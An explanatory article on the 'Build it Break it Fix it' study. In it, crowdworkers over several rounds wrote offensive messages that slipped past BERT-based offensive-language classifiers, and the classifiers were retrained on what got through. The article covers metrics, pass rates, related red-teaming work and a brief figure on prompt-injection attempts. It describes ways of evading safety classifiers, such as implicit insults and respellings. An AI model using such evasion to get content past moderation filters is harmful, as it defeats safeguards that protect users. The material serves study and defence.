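# Build-it, break-it, fix-it rounds for offensive language classifiers in dialogue

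## What problem were the rounds meant to solve?

An offensive language classifier is a program that labels a piece of text as either offensive or safe. Websites use these classifiers to hide comments or send them to human moderators. Chatbot developers use them to screen what users type and what the bot is about to reply. Most classifiers learn from thousands of messages that people have labeled by hand. A learning algorithm adjusts the program until its labels match the human ones as often as possible. Developers then measure the classifier's quality on a test set, a portion of the labeled messages held back from training.

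"Build it, break it, fix it" is a way of training a classifier against people who are trying to get past it. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) applied it to offensive language. The researchers, from Facebook AI Research and Virginia Tech, asked crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark safe. The researchers retrained the classifier on the messages that got through, then asked the workers to fool the new version. They ran three rounds of this on single messages and one on replies within a conversation. A message counted as offensive if it would be out of place in "a friendly conversation with someone you just met online."

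### Why a good test score can mislead

The simplest filter is a list of banned words. In *Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision* (2018), Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues compiled one with more than 800 entries at Amazon. Most of what it flagged was offensive, but like other such lists, it missed a great deal. Word lists miss respelled words, sarcasm, and some personal attacks that look harmless without the earlier conversation.

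A classifier that learns from examples does better than a word list, but the messages used to test it normally come from the same source as its training messages, so its score only measures how well it handles similar messages. Someone who wants to get an insult past a filter has good reason to write something different, and can look at what the filter blocked and try again.

Microsoft put its chatbot Tay, the standard cautionary example, on Twitter on March 23, 2016, to learn habits of speech from the people who talked to it. The company withdrew it in less than 24 hours because it was posting racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users and said it had built in filters and stress-tested the bot beforehand. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue that developers should expect this of any software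 that keeps learning from the public. Tay wrote text rather than classifying it, so it is only loosely comparable to a classifier, but Microsoft's testing had not prepared it for users who wanted it to fail.

Two studies attacked classifiers directly. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) tested Perspective API, a service from Google and its sister unit Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity (it will run until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Small changes that left the insult readable lowered the toxicity scores of nine abusive sample phrases from 79% or more to 20% or less. Phrases in which a "not" canceled the insult still scored high.

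A year later, in *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt seven hate speech classifiers from earlier research. The classifiers did well only on the kind of data they were trained on, and simple automatic edits to the text weakened all seven. Training on edited text restored much of the lost performance for most kinds of edit, but did almost nothing for some.

They also reran Hosseini and colleagues' examples on Perspective and got much higher toxicity scores than before, which suggests that Google had updated it. A new combination of edits then lowered the scores again. A single repair seems to protect a classifier only against attacks its developers have already seen, which is a fair argument for repeating the cycle of attack and repair.

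The edits in these studies disguised offensive text that already existed. A person who writes a message from scratch has more ways to evade a classifier, because a sentence can be offensive without containing an offensive word. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), which audited five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries, found that all five still let through too much implicit hate speech. The services often predicted hate from the mere mention of a group, with words such as "black."

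### The baseline classifier and its scores

Dinan and colleagues needed a reasonably good classifier for the workers to attack in the first round, so they trained one on Wikipedia Toxic Comments, a public dataset of comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles.

The collection grew out of *Ex Machina*, for which Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had at least ten crowdworkers judge whether each comment was a personal attack. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, only 0.9% were attacks, too few to learn from. The researchers therefore added comments that users blocked by Wikipedia for attacking others had written around the time of their block, and 16.9% of these were attacks. The raters agreed only moderately, scoring 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

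Dinan and colleagues used a later version, which Google had released for a 2018 competition on the website Kaggle. Khatri and colleagues counted 159,571 comments in it. Its six labels are toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. A comment carries a label if most of its raters assigned it, according to TensorFlow's description of the data. Dinan and colleagues followed Khatri and colleagues in merging the six labels into a single class, so a comment with any of them counts as offensive. About 10% of the comments are offensive by this definition.

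They trained two classifiers on this material. The first was fastText, a fast and simple method that turns each word into a list of numbers (a vector), averages the vectors in a message, and computes a label from the average. Averaging ignores word order, so "you are nice, not stupid" and "you are stupid, not nice" get the same label.

The second used BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018 after training it on a large body of text to learn general patterns of English. Its 12 layers compute a representation of each word that depends on the words around it. Dinan and colleagues added one small layer that predicts a label from BERT's output at a marker placed before the first word, then trained the whole network on the Wikipedia comments. The result is the baseline classifier, A0.

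Precision and recall measure how well the classifier works. **Precision** is the share of flagged messages that are offensive, and **recall** is the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags. On the Wikipedia test comments, the baseline had a precision of 85.3% and a recall of 81.5%. These figures mean that for every 100 offensive comments, it catches about 82, misses about 18, and wrongly flags about 14 that aren't offensive.

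Either number alone is easy to inflate. A classifier that flags everything has perfect recall, and one that flags only the single crudest message in the set probably has perfect precision. **F1** combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. If 10% of messages are offensive and a classifier flags them all, its recall is 100% and its precision 10%. The ordinary average would be a flattering 55%, while F1 is about 18%. For the baseline the formula gives 83.4, against 71.4 for fastText. (F1 scores here are on a scale of 0 to 100, and unless otherwise stated they are for the offensive class.)

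The baseline's precision is high partly because about 10% of the comments in the test set are offensive. If only 1% were, roughly the share of attacks that Wulczyn and colleagues found in their random sample, there would be 9,900 safe comments for every 100 offensive ones, instead of about 900. If the baseline flagged the same proportion of safe comments as before, the 14 false alarms would grow to about 150. Only about a third of the flagged comments would then be offensive, compared with 85% in the test set. This estimate is rough because safe comments from quarrelsome users may be easier to mistake for abuse than ordinary ones.

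Earlier work often used weighted F1, the average of the F1 scores for the offensive and safe classes, weighted by class size. With nine safe messages for every offensive one, the safe class gets 90% of the weight.

| Classifier | Test messages | F1, offensive class | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | Wikipedia comments | 71.4 | 94.8 |
| Khatri and colleagues' system | Wikipedia comments | not given | 95.4 |
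| BERT (the baseline, A0) | Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 96.7 |
| BERT (the baseline, A0) | Adversarial messages, rounds 1–3 | 0.0 | 84.6 |

On the Wikipedia comments, a 12-point gap between fastText and BERT shrinks to 2 points under weighted F1. The problem is worse in the last row, which comes from a test set of 2,700 safe messages and 300 offensive ones that workers had slipped past the baseline. The baseline misses all 300 because only messages it had marked safe could enter the collection, but its weighted F1 is still 84.6.

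A classifier that marks all 3,000 messages safe has 100% recall and 90% precision on the safe class, so its F1 is 94.7 for that class and 0 for the offensive class. Weighting the two scores by nine tenths and one tenth gives an average of 85.3. The baseline scores slightly lower because it flagged a few safe messages. Dinan and colleagues report both weighted F1 and offensive-class F1 but favor the latter, which is surely right for a classifier meant to find offensive messages.

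The paper's comparison with the earlier system is, if anything, too modest. The 95.4 it quotes matches the score of a version also trained on Reddit and Twitter messages. The same design scored 90.2 when trained only on Wikipedia comments. Khatri and colleagues then tested that Wikipedia-only version on remarks that people had made to chatbots during a competition, and its F1 dropped to 74.0. This drop could happen without anyone trying to fool the classifier, because people talk to a bot differently from how they argue on a discussion page. The chatbot remarks had a median length of 4 words, compared with 23 for the Wikipedia comments. Wikipedia comments were therefore a convenient starting point for a paper about safety in dialogue, but it was doubtful that they were enough on their own.

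### Where the protocol came from

The name comes from a computer security contest described in *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016). They designed it because existing contests rewarded people for breaking software and seldom for writing software that is hard to break. In the first phase, teams built a program to a given specification, such as a bank and a cash machine that exchange messages securely. In the second, teams looked for flaws in one another's programs and submitted a test case for each flaw. In the third, the builders fixed the flaws that other teams had found. The three contests held in 2015 drew 116 teams.

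If a single fix made several failing tests pass, the organizers counted those tests as one flaw when scoring. In the spring contest, builders addressed 2,252 test cases with 375 fixes. The organizers could also settle most disputes automatically by running each test on a reference program known to be correct, and accepting the test only if the reference passed and the target failed.

Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, applied the idea to language processing with a workshop competition called "Build It Break It, The Language Edition." They made a more general form of the complaint about test sets above, arguing that a program trained to minimize its average error can ignore whatever is rare in its training data, such as negation, with little effect on that average, and that a test set from the same source will barely reveal the problem.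 They added that users are likely to attack any released system for fun.

Outside builders entered systems for only one of the competition's two tasks, which was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The breakers made slight changes to real sentences, such as turning "I love this movie!" into "I'm mad for this movie!". A pair of sentences broke a system if the system got one right and the other wrong. Between 24% and 29% of the pairs broke each of the six review systems. The workshop ran only one round of building and breaking, with no fixing phase. It also had no equivalent of the reference program. The breakers labeled their own sentences, and the organizers later found some of the labels questionable.

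The idea of repeating the rounds came from a different line of work. *Mastering the Dungeon* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which Jason Weston co-wrote before the 2019 paper, introduced a procedure called Mechanical Turker Descent, named after Amazon's crowdwork marketplace. Thirty workers each trained a pet dragon in a text adventure game by writing commands and the actions that should follow. The researchers trained one model per worker, scored it on the other workers' examples, and paid the leading workers a bonus. They then pooled everyone's examples for the next round, and ran five rounds in all. While writing, workers could see whether the current model already handled an example, which gave them a reason to look for harder ones. Models trained on these examples did better than models trained on examples collected at the same total cost without the game.

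Dinan and colleagues present three things as their own contribution: using crowdworkers instead of teams of researchers, adding a fixing stage in which they retrain the classifier, and repeating the whole sequence. All three are new relative to the language workshop, but the security contest already had a fixing phase, and the dragon game already had crowdworkers and rounds. The novelty is in combining these parts and applying them to offensive language, where real attackers exist.

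The rounds used people to create attacks, while other researchers were generating them by algorithm, because people can tell when a change to a sentence alters its meaning. An algorithm can usually alter an image slightly without changing what it shows, but a small change to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and a weak model may fail to detect the reversal.

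## How does one round work?

Dinan and colleagues set out their method as a loop of four steps:

1. **Build it.** Train a classifier to detect offensive messages. The loop starts with the baseline, A0, which had learned only from Wikipedia comments.
2. **Break it.** Ask crowdworkers for messages that they consider offensive but the classifier marks safe.
3. **Fix it.** Train a new classifier on the messages that got through, together with the older data.
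4. **Repeat.** Let the workers attack the new classifier, then retrain again.

A round consists of breaking the classifier and then fixing it. In round 1, the workers attacked A0, and the researchers used the results to train A1. Rounds 2 and 3 produced A2 and A3. Each round yielded 1,000 offensive messages that had been classified as safe. In a further round, with A3 as the newest target, the workers made their attacks within conversations.

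### The workers' task

Dinan and colleagues asked for messages that would not be "ok to send" in a friendly chat with a stranger met online. They used this wording to avoid imposing their own definition of offensive language. A friendly chat rules out many kinds of content, and the researchers specified a stranger met online to mimic a public forum.

This standard is stricter than the one used to label the Wikipedia comments. Asking a stranger how much they weigh is out of place in a friendly chat, but it isn't obscene, threatening or hateful, and it is hardly an insult. So some messages probably got past A0 because the workers applied a stricter standard than the one it had learned, not because they had disguised anything.

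The task ran in a chat window. The window showed the worker's score so far and instructions to write, from scratch, a message that the worker believed was "not ok" but the system would mark as "ok." The verdict appeared after a short wait, and a message marked "ok" earned a point. If the verdict was "not ok," the worker could try once more for the same point. A session offered five points, so a worker wrote between five and ten messages.

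Dinan and colleagues allowed two tries so that workers could learn from the results and find the classifier's weak spots. The workers saw only whether a message had passed, whereas the researchers who attacked Perspective could watch its toxicity score change with each edit.

Half the time, the system also gave the worker a topic from a crowdsourced list of 1,365 subjects for open-ended conversation, including commuting, Gouda cheese, podcasts and bowling. Dinan and colleagues wanted varied messages, and without topics many workers might have sent the same few insults. The topics may also have made the data harder to classify, since an insult about someone's taste in Gouda shares most of its words with harmless small talk.

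The points had no cash value. In an appendix, Dinan and colleagues add that workers received bonuses for good effort, but they don't explain how they judged effort. They write that they used points because turning data collection into a game improves the data, and they cite the dragon game of Yang and colleagues as evidence. That game is weak evidence for unpaid points, since its trainers competed for money.

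Keeping money out of the scoring was probably wise, because workers could easily earn points dishonestly. A worker could send a friendly message, which the classifier would correctly mark safe. The system couldn't distinguish this from a successful attack, in which an offensive message is marked safe, because any program that could would have caught the attack. In the security contest of Ruef and colleagues, a correct reference program settled such cases, but here the label relied on the worker's own claim that the message was offensive.

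Dinan and colleagues report that the messages they collected were clearly offensive, but don't describe having a second person check each one. A year later, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) collected conversations in which workers goaded chatbots into unsafe replies for *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. The researchers had three other people verify the labels.

### Two classifiers to beat

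In round 1, a message only had to get past A0. From round 2 on, it had to get past both A0 and the newest classifier (A1 in round 2, A2 in round 3). If either classifier flagged the message, the worker got no point.

Dinan and colleagues don't explain why they kept A0 as a target. One benefit is that workers couldn't earn points for crude insults that A0 caught but a retrained classifier might no longer recognize. This hardly mattered in practice, because only 0.6% of the messages in round 2 and 0.8% in round 3 got past the newest classifier but not past A0.

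Workers in round 3 looked for offensive messages that A2 would miss, and A1 had no part in the round. A2 therefore misses all 100 offensive messages in the round's test set, while A1 flags 22, but this doesn't make A2 the worse classifier.

### One joke in two rounds

An invented example shows what enters the dataset. In round 1, a worker gets the topic "podcasts" and makes two attempts. In round 2, another worker happens to think of the same joke as the first worker.

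| Round and try | Message | A0 | A1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, try 1 | Your podcast is stupid and so are you. | offensive | not yet trained | no point, left out |
| Round 1, try 2 | With a face like yours, podcasting was a wise choice. | safe | not yet trained | point, kept |
| Round 2, try 1 | With a face like yours, podcasting was a wise choice. | safe | offensive | no point, left out |
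| Round 2, try 2 | Your podcast cured my insomnia. | safe | safe | point, kept |

A0 catches the bluntest insult in the table, so it doesn't enter the dataset. The joke about the face gets past A0, so it enters with the label "offensive" and has an 80% chance of going into the training data. Suppose it does and A1 learns to flag it, though a single message among thousands might change nothing. When the joke comes up again in round 2, A0 still misses it, but the researchers don't collect it again because A1 catches it. The insomnia joke gets past both classifiers and becomes part of the data for A2.

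The collection therefore contains only successful attacks. Dinan and colleagues counted the failed attempts to measure how hard each round was. As a result, blunt abuse is scarce in the adversarial messages, and the retrained classifiers have to learn to detect it mainly from the Wikipedia comments.

### Fixing the classifier

The researchers split each round's messages into training, validation and test sets, and used the validation set to choose settings. Each test set had 100 offensive messages, so missing one lowered recall by one percentage point.

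All the collected messages are offensive, so a classifier given only these could get a perfect score by flagging everything. The researchers therefore added nine safe messages for every offensive one, roughly the proportion in the Wikipedia data. The per-round figures below are the paper's totals divided by three.

| Part | Offensive, one round | Safe, one round | Offensive, three rounds | Safe, three rounds |
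|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 800 | 7,200 | 2,400 | 21,600 |
| Validation | 100 | 900 | 300 | 2,700 |
| Test | 100 | 900 | 300 | 2,700 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 27,000 |

The safe messages came from ConvAI2, the dataset of a 2018 chatbot competition. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes how crowdworkers chatted in pairs to get to know each other, each playing a persona based on a short list of facts such as "I like to ski" or "I recently got a cat." The competition took most of this text from an older collection, Persona-Chat, which had 162,064 utterances from 10,907 conversations, according to *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018).

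Even friendly chat can include a rude remark, so two crowdworkers independently reviewed each utterance by the same standard as before, and the researchers used only those that passed. The resulting text is fairly tame because nobody wrote safe messages meant to look offensive.

Each adversarial classifier was trained on the Wikipedia comments and on every adversarial round so far. A3, for example, was trained on the Wikipedia comments and the training messages from rounds 1, 2 and 3. Training only on the newest round could have brought back weaknesses that earlier rounds had fixed.

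The Wikipedia training set has about 115,000 comments, while round 1 added only 8,000 messages, including the safe ones. If training sampled each source in proportion to its size, only about one message in fifteen would come from the new data. The researchers instead used a mixing weight to set how often training draws on each source, and chose its value based on results on the validation messages. They don't report the values.

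During training, the classifier gives each message a probability of being offensive, and the algorithm adjusts the network to reduce a penalty called **cross-entropy loss**. For a single message the penalty is

loss = −ln(probability given to the correct label)

The penalty is about 0.1 if the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 if it gives that label only 10%. A confident mistake therefore gets a much larger penalty than a narrow one.

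The last adjustment concerned the point at which the classifier flags a message. In simplified form, its final layer computes

score = w · h + b

The classifier flags a message if its score, w · h + b, is above zero. Here h is the list of numbers that BERT produces for the message, w is a list of learned weights, and b is a single number called the bias. Suppose w · h is −0.4. With a bias of 0.1, the score is −0.3 and the message passes as safe, but with a bias of 0.5, the score is 0.1 and the classifier flags it. Raising the bias makes the classifier flag more messages, which catches more offensive ones but usually causes more false alarms.

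Training on cross-entropy loss doesn't optimize F1 directly, so Dinan and colleagues trained the weights first and then adjusted the bias on the validation messages to get the best F1 on the offensive class. For the adversarial classifiers, these messages came from the adversarial rounds. The tuning didn't account for performance on Wikipedia comments, so it could lower that performance in order to catch more attacks.

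### The standard collection as a control

If A1 resists attacks better than A0, the extra training data alone might explain it. The added messages follow the workers' standard of offensiveness and come with safe text from ordinary chat. Such data might help even if its writers weren't trying to fool a classifier.

To separate these effects, the researchers ran the standard collection, in which crowdworkers submitted messages they considered offensive. The instructions were the same, except that there was no classifier to beat. The researchers again collected 3,000 messages in three batches of 1,000, and added nine safe messages for each offensive one. They trained the classifiers S1, S2 and S3 on one, two and three of these batches, along with the Wikipedia comments. A1 and S1 therefore had the same amount of new data, as did A2 and S2, and A3 and S3.

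This controls well for quantity, but less well for cost. A worker facing a classifier could need several attempts to produce one usable message, while the standard collection had no classifier to reject messages. Yang and colleagues matched their comparison group by total pay, which is more useful to someone with a fixed budget.

The two collections may also have differed in their prompts. Dinan and colleagues mention the list of topics only for the adversarial collection. If workers in the standard collection wrote without topics, that could explain some of the differences in language between the two.

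The researchers also tuned the two kinds of classifier differently, choosing settings for the standard classifiers using standard validation messages and for the adversarial classifiers using adversarial ones. The adversarial classifiers therefore have an advantage on adversarial test messages because they were both trained and tuned on such messages. The comparison still shows which collection yields the sturdier classifier, but not how much of the difference is due to the training messages alone.

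### The public release

Dinan and colleagues released their data through ParlAI, Facebook's open-source software for training and testing dialogue systems. Users can load the adversarial messages from one or more rounds, so they can repeat the comparison between rounds. They can also load the standard messages, and the conversational replies with or without the preceding text. ParlAI's owner archived its code repository on November 3, 2023, making it read-only.

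The release includes two trained classifiers, one for single messages and one for replies, but neither is A3. According to ParlAI's *Model Zoo*, the classifier for single messages was trained on the standard messages, the adversarial messages and Wikipedia. Its F1 on the adversarial test messages is 80.8, compared with 67.6 for A3, so anyone who downloads it to check the paper's results will be testing a considerably better classifier. The training command published with the data starts from a network pretrained on Reddit rather than from BERT, which may account for part of the difference.

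Later descriptions of the dataset can also mislead. Xu and colleagues, whose team included Dinan and Weston, reported 8,000 offensive messages in the standard data and a further 16,000 in the adversarial data. The 2019 paper reports 3,000 and 6,000, and half of the 6,000 are replies in conversations. Counting safe messages, one round has 8,000 training messages and two rounds have 16,000, so the later figures may include safe messages. The 2019 figures are the ones to use, and they fit the released test sets, which have 3,000 messages each.

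## How often did workers fool the classifier in each round?

Workers fooled the baseline classifier, A0, most of the time, but found each retrained version harder to fool. Dinan and colleagues report this with two measures. The **worker score** is the number of points, out of five, that a worker earned in one session, with two tries for each point. The **pass rate** is the share of submitted messages that every classifier under attack marked safe.

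| Round | Classifiers under attack | Average worker score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A0 | 4.56 | 74.3% |
| 2 | A0 and A1 | 2.56 | 31.1% |
| 3 | A0 and A2 | 1.60 | 18.3% |

Workers wrote about 1.3 messages for each success in round 1, 3.2 in round 2 and 5.5 in round 3 (1 divided by the pass rate). If the researchers kept every successful attack, the 1,000 they collected took about 1,350 messages in round 1 and 5,500 in round 3.

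In the first round, A0 caught only 26% of the messages the workers sent, compared with about 82% of the offensive Wikipedia comments in its own test set. The workers' attempts to fool it explain only part of this gap, because A0 also missed 42% of the test messages from the standard collection, whose writers weren't trying to fool a classifier.

### How the scores and pass rates fit together

Suppose that every message has the same chance p of passing, and that a second try is as likely to succeed as a first. A worker then misses a point only when both tries fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)². Over five points,

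expected score = 5 × (1 − (1 − p)²)

In round 3, p is 0.183. The chance of failing twice is 0.817 × 0.817, or about 0.67, which leaves a 0.33 chance of earning each point and an expected score of 1.66. The same calculation gives 4.67 for round 1 and 2.63 for round 2. All three are close to the actual scores, so the scores and the pass rates are really one piece of evidence, not two. (The formula fails for the conversational round, where the average score of 2.89 is far too low for the pass rate.)

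The actual scores are all slightly below the predicted ones, which suggests that second tries succeeded less often than first tries. If every worker finished the session, the figures imply that 77% of first tries and 61% of second tries passed in round 1, and 35% and 24% in round 2. Only workers who had just failed got a second try, so weaker attackers made more of them, and the lower rate doesn't mean that seeing the verdict made workers worse. Still, there is no sign that workers learned much from a single "not ok".

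### Two verdicts on the same messages

The falling scores alone don't prove that the classifiers improved, because the workers in round 2 might have been less inventive or less interested than those in round 1. But A0 remained a target throughout, so Dinan and colleagues could report how two classifiers judged the same messages.

| Verdict on a message | Round 2 (A0 and A1) | Round 3 (A0 and A2) |
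|---|---|---|
| Both marked it safe | 31.1% | 18.3% |
| Only the newer classifier flagged it | 44.7% | 64.9% |
| Only A0 flagged it | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Both flagged it | 23.7% | 16.1% |

On its own, A0 would have marked 75.8% of the messages safe in round 2 and 83.2% in round 3 (the sum of the table's first two rows). The newer classifiers would have marked fewer safe: 31.7% for A1 in round 2 and 19.1% for A2 in round 3 (the sum of the first and third rows). The gap is 44 percentage points in round 2 and 64 in round 3. Worker skill can't explain it, because both classifiers in each round were tested on the same messages from the same people.

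If anything, the comparison is unfair to the newer classifiers. Workers saw a single verdict, which A0 almost never changed, so anyone who adjusted a message after a failure was in effect adjusting it to get past A1 or A2. A0 missed more than three quarters of the messages even though workers were mostly working against a different classifier.

Having to fool two classifiers instead of one explains almost none of the fall in pass rates. The later rates were 43 and 56 points lower than in round 1, and they would have been less than a point higher if workers had not also had to fool A0.

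A0 never changed, so it can also be used to compare the workers' performance across rounds. It let through 74.3% of their messages in round 1, 75.8% in round 2 and 83.2% in round 3. If the workers had become lazier or less able, A0 should have caught more of their messages, but it caught fewer. However, workers who ran out of clever insults may have turned to milder ones, which A0 would also let through.

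Pass rates don't count false alarms, so a classifier that flagged every message would have a pass rate of zero. A1 and A2's scores on held-out messages show that they didn't do this, which we couldn't have learned from pass rates alone.

The evidence that A2 improved on A1 is weaker, because Dinan and colleagues don't report how A1 would have classified everything submitted in round 3. The 31.7% for A1 and the 19.1% for A2 come from different messages, possibly by different people. Retraining is still the most likely explanation for the drop, because A0 missed a larger share of the round 3 messages than of the earlier ones.

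### Practice and effort

Dinan and colleagues don't say whether the same workers came back for later rounds, or how long anyone spent on a message. Returning workers would have had practice, which probably helps. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe writing questions to fool a fixed question-answering program. When one of them worked alone, the share of questions that fooled it rose from 0% in the first session to 44%, 50% and 61% in the next three. These figures come from only 49 questions, and sessions with two annotators showed no clear trend, so they draw no strong conclusions. If workers did return and practice helped them, the falling pass rates understate how much the classifiers improved.

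Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran a cleaner test in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, with some workers attacking a retrained classifier and others attacking one that never changed. The classifiers judged whether a sentence follows from a given paragraph. The study ran 20 rounds with separate groups of workers, collected 550 sentences per group in each round, and paid a bonus for each successful attack that other people confirmed. The success rate stayed roughly constant against the unchanged classifier and fell against the retrained one, so repeating the rounds doesn't by itself make success rarer, at least on that task. The study used only ten paragraphs, chosen so that the classifier could improve quickly, and is weak evidence of how fast an offensive language classifier should improve.

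The closest comparison in subject matter is *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), in which 20 trained annotators tried to fool a hate speech classifier over four rounds. They succeeded with 54.7% of their entries in the first round, then 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7%. The researchers suspect that these figures understate how much the classifier improved, because the annotators were also becoming more skilled. The researchers also changed the instructions between rounds, so the leveling off at the end is hard to interpret.

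### Errors in the count

The paper gives no error bars for the scores or pass rates. A rough estimate from the numbers of messages worked out above puts the margin of error at about 2 percentage points in round 1 and 1 point in round 3, if the messages were independent of one another. The true margins are wider because messages by the same worker tend to be alike, but even wider margins can't plausibly account for a fall of 56 points.

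A larger source of uncertainty is that the researchers ran the sequence only once. Different workers in round 1 would have written different training messages, which would have produced a different A1 for round 2. Nobody knows how much the results would vary across repeats.

Only the workers' word established that each "successful" attack was offensive. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), whose team included Dinan and Weston, did check successes in *Adversarial NLI*, a similar project about whether one text follows from another. In their first round, the program disagreed with the writer on 29.68% of examples, but only 18.33% of all examples were disagreements in which other people confirmed the writer's label. In the second round, the figures were 16.59% and 8.07%. About 38% of apparent successes therefore failed the check in the first round and 51% in the second. Logical relations between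 texts may be harder to label than insults, so these shares don't carry over directly. A similar rise is plausible, though, because mistakes and cheating make up more of the apparent successes as honest ones become rarer.

Such errors matter when comparing systems. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that two systems with the same true rate of successful attacks can appear to differ if the method for judging success makes different errors on each. A similar calculation works here. If a share h of the attempts is harmless, then

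pass rate = (1 − h) × (pass rate of offensive attempts) + h × (pass rate of harmless attempts)

Suppose that 10% of attempts were harmless and all of them passed. The pass rate for offensive attempts would then be 71% in round 1, close to the reported 74.3%, but only 9% in round 3, half the reported figure. Harmless attempts would make the later classifiers look worse than they are, and the real fall would be steeper. They could account for the fall only if they were common in round 1 and much rarer later, but Nie and colleagues' figures suggest the opposite. However, if a newer classifier wrongly flagged harmless attempts, it would look better than it is, because the count would include those false alarms as stopped attacks.

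### Why a low pass rate is not a limit on attackers

A pass rate of 18.3% may sound fairly safe, but it describes a single message, and an abusive user can keep trying. With K independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

At the round 3 pass rate, the chance that at least one try fools the classifier is 33% for two tries, 64% for five, 87% for ten and 98% for twenty. Chouldechova and colleagues give the more extreme example of an attack that works 1% of the time, which has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They warn against comparing success rates based on different numbers of tries. The worker score counts the best of two tries, so it can't be compared with a score from a study that allowed ten.

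Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overstate how much persistence helps. VentureBeat reports an example from Anthropic's published tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The attack was prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. In one setting without extra safeguards, it succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 99% within 25. Persistence clearly helped, but in some cases every attempt failed.

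Another weakness of a text classifier is that it labels the same message the same way every time until someone retrains it, so a user who finds one insult that passes can send it to a thousand people or share it with friends.

The workers also had little reason to persist, since the points were worth no money. The time each success takes might be a better measure. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used it in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, and they call the 2019 rounds the closest precedent for their approach. Their classifier judged whether a sentence continuing a story described an injury to a character. In the main experiment, they randomly assigned contractors to classifiers each day without telling them which, and had other people check the results. Retraining doubled the time per success for contractors using an editing tool. In a smaller test without the tool,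 the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, with 95% confidence intervals of 16 to 24 and 31 to 67. A score out of five wouldn't show that an ordinary contractor could still fool the retrained classifier in under an hour on average.

Even time per success depends on who is attacking. Ziegler and colleagues found that their contractors mostly produced borderline cases, while the researchers could find blatant ones. In the follow-up post *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Daniel Ziegler (writing as dmz, 2022) reports that a colleague took about 40 minutes to find a sentence that got past the classifier, in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the contractors' habits. The same could be true of A1 and A2. If the workers in round 2 mostly reused the tricks of round 1, the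 pass rate would fall sharply even though someone with a new trick might still get through as easily as before.

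## How did the offensive messages change?

When workers had to get past a classifier, they almost stopped using obscenities, and more of their messages were offensive only because of what they implied. The evidence from Dinan and colleagues is a hand annotation of 200 sampled messages and an automatic count of obscenities and the word "not" in all the messages. The hand annotation included no messages from rounds 2 and 3, so much less is known about how the language changed after round 1.

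### Explicit and implicit offense

Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, sorted abusive language by whether it targets a particular person or a group, and whether it is explicit or implicit. Explicit abuse is unambiguous in its potential to be abusive, for example because it contains a slur. Implicit abuse isn't immediately apparent, often because the writer uses sarcasm or ambiguous words. One of their examples, which calls someone's intelligence "so breathtaking," reads as a compliment unless you know that the writer was reacting to a beauty pageant contestant's bad answer to a question.

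Two readers can disagree about what is unambiguous. *Implicitly Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder, 2021) uses a test that is easier to apply. It counts abuse as implicit when no unambiguously abusive word, such as "dumbass" or "scum," conveys it. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) notes that most detection research separates explicit from implicit abuse in a similar way, by looking for slurs or profanity, although linguists understand these terms differently. It adds that such words can also mislead a classifier, since people often swear without abusing anyone.

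The word-based test suits the 2019 data because Dinan and colleagues counted offensive words. By this test, "Your podcast is stupid and so are you" is explicit, and "With a face like yours, podcasting was a wise choice" is implicit.

Wiegand and colleagues list several subtypes of implicit abuse, including stereotypes, insulting comparisons ("You sing like a dying bird"), and euphemisms, which usually contain a negation ("I'm not excited about your existence"). They expected that classifiers could learn most subtypes to some extent from suitable examples. They thought the hardest would be jokes, sarcasm, and other messages that require world knowledge and inference to understand.

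### Why the offensive words disappeared

The baseline classifier, A0, was trained on Wikipedia comments, where most of the abuse is explicit. Wiegand and colleagues checked a larger version of the dataset against a lexicon of abusive words and found at least one such word in 76.7% of the abusive comments, the highest share among eight datasets. A classifier can score well on this data by giving offensive words a lot of weight, even if it learns little about abuse that contains none.

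In the rounds, a classifier like this filters the data. It keeps out messages that contain offensive words, so the messages that remain have to be offensive in some other way. This would change the data even if the workers ignored the classifier's predictions and wrote whatever came to mind.

A0 let through 42% of the standard test messages but 74.3% of the messages workers wrote in round 1, so the filter explains only part of the change in language. The rest comes from what the workers chose to write, perhaps influenced by the conversation topics.

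From round 2 on, avoiding offensive words was probably no longer enough to fool the classifier. A1 had trained on 800 successful attacks from round 1, almost none of which contained an obscenity.

### What the annotators found

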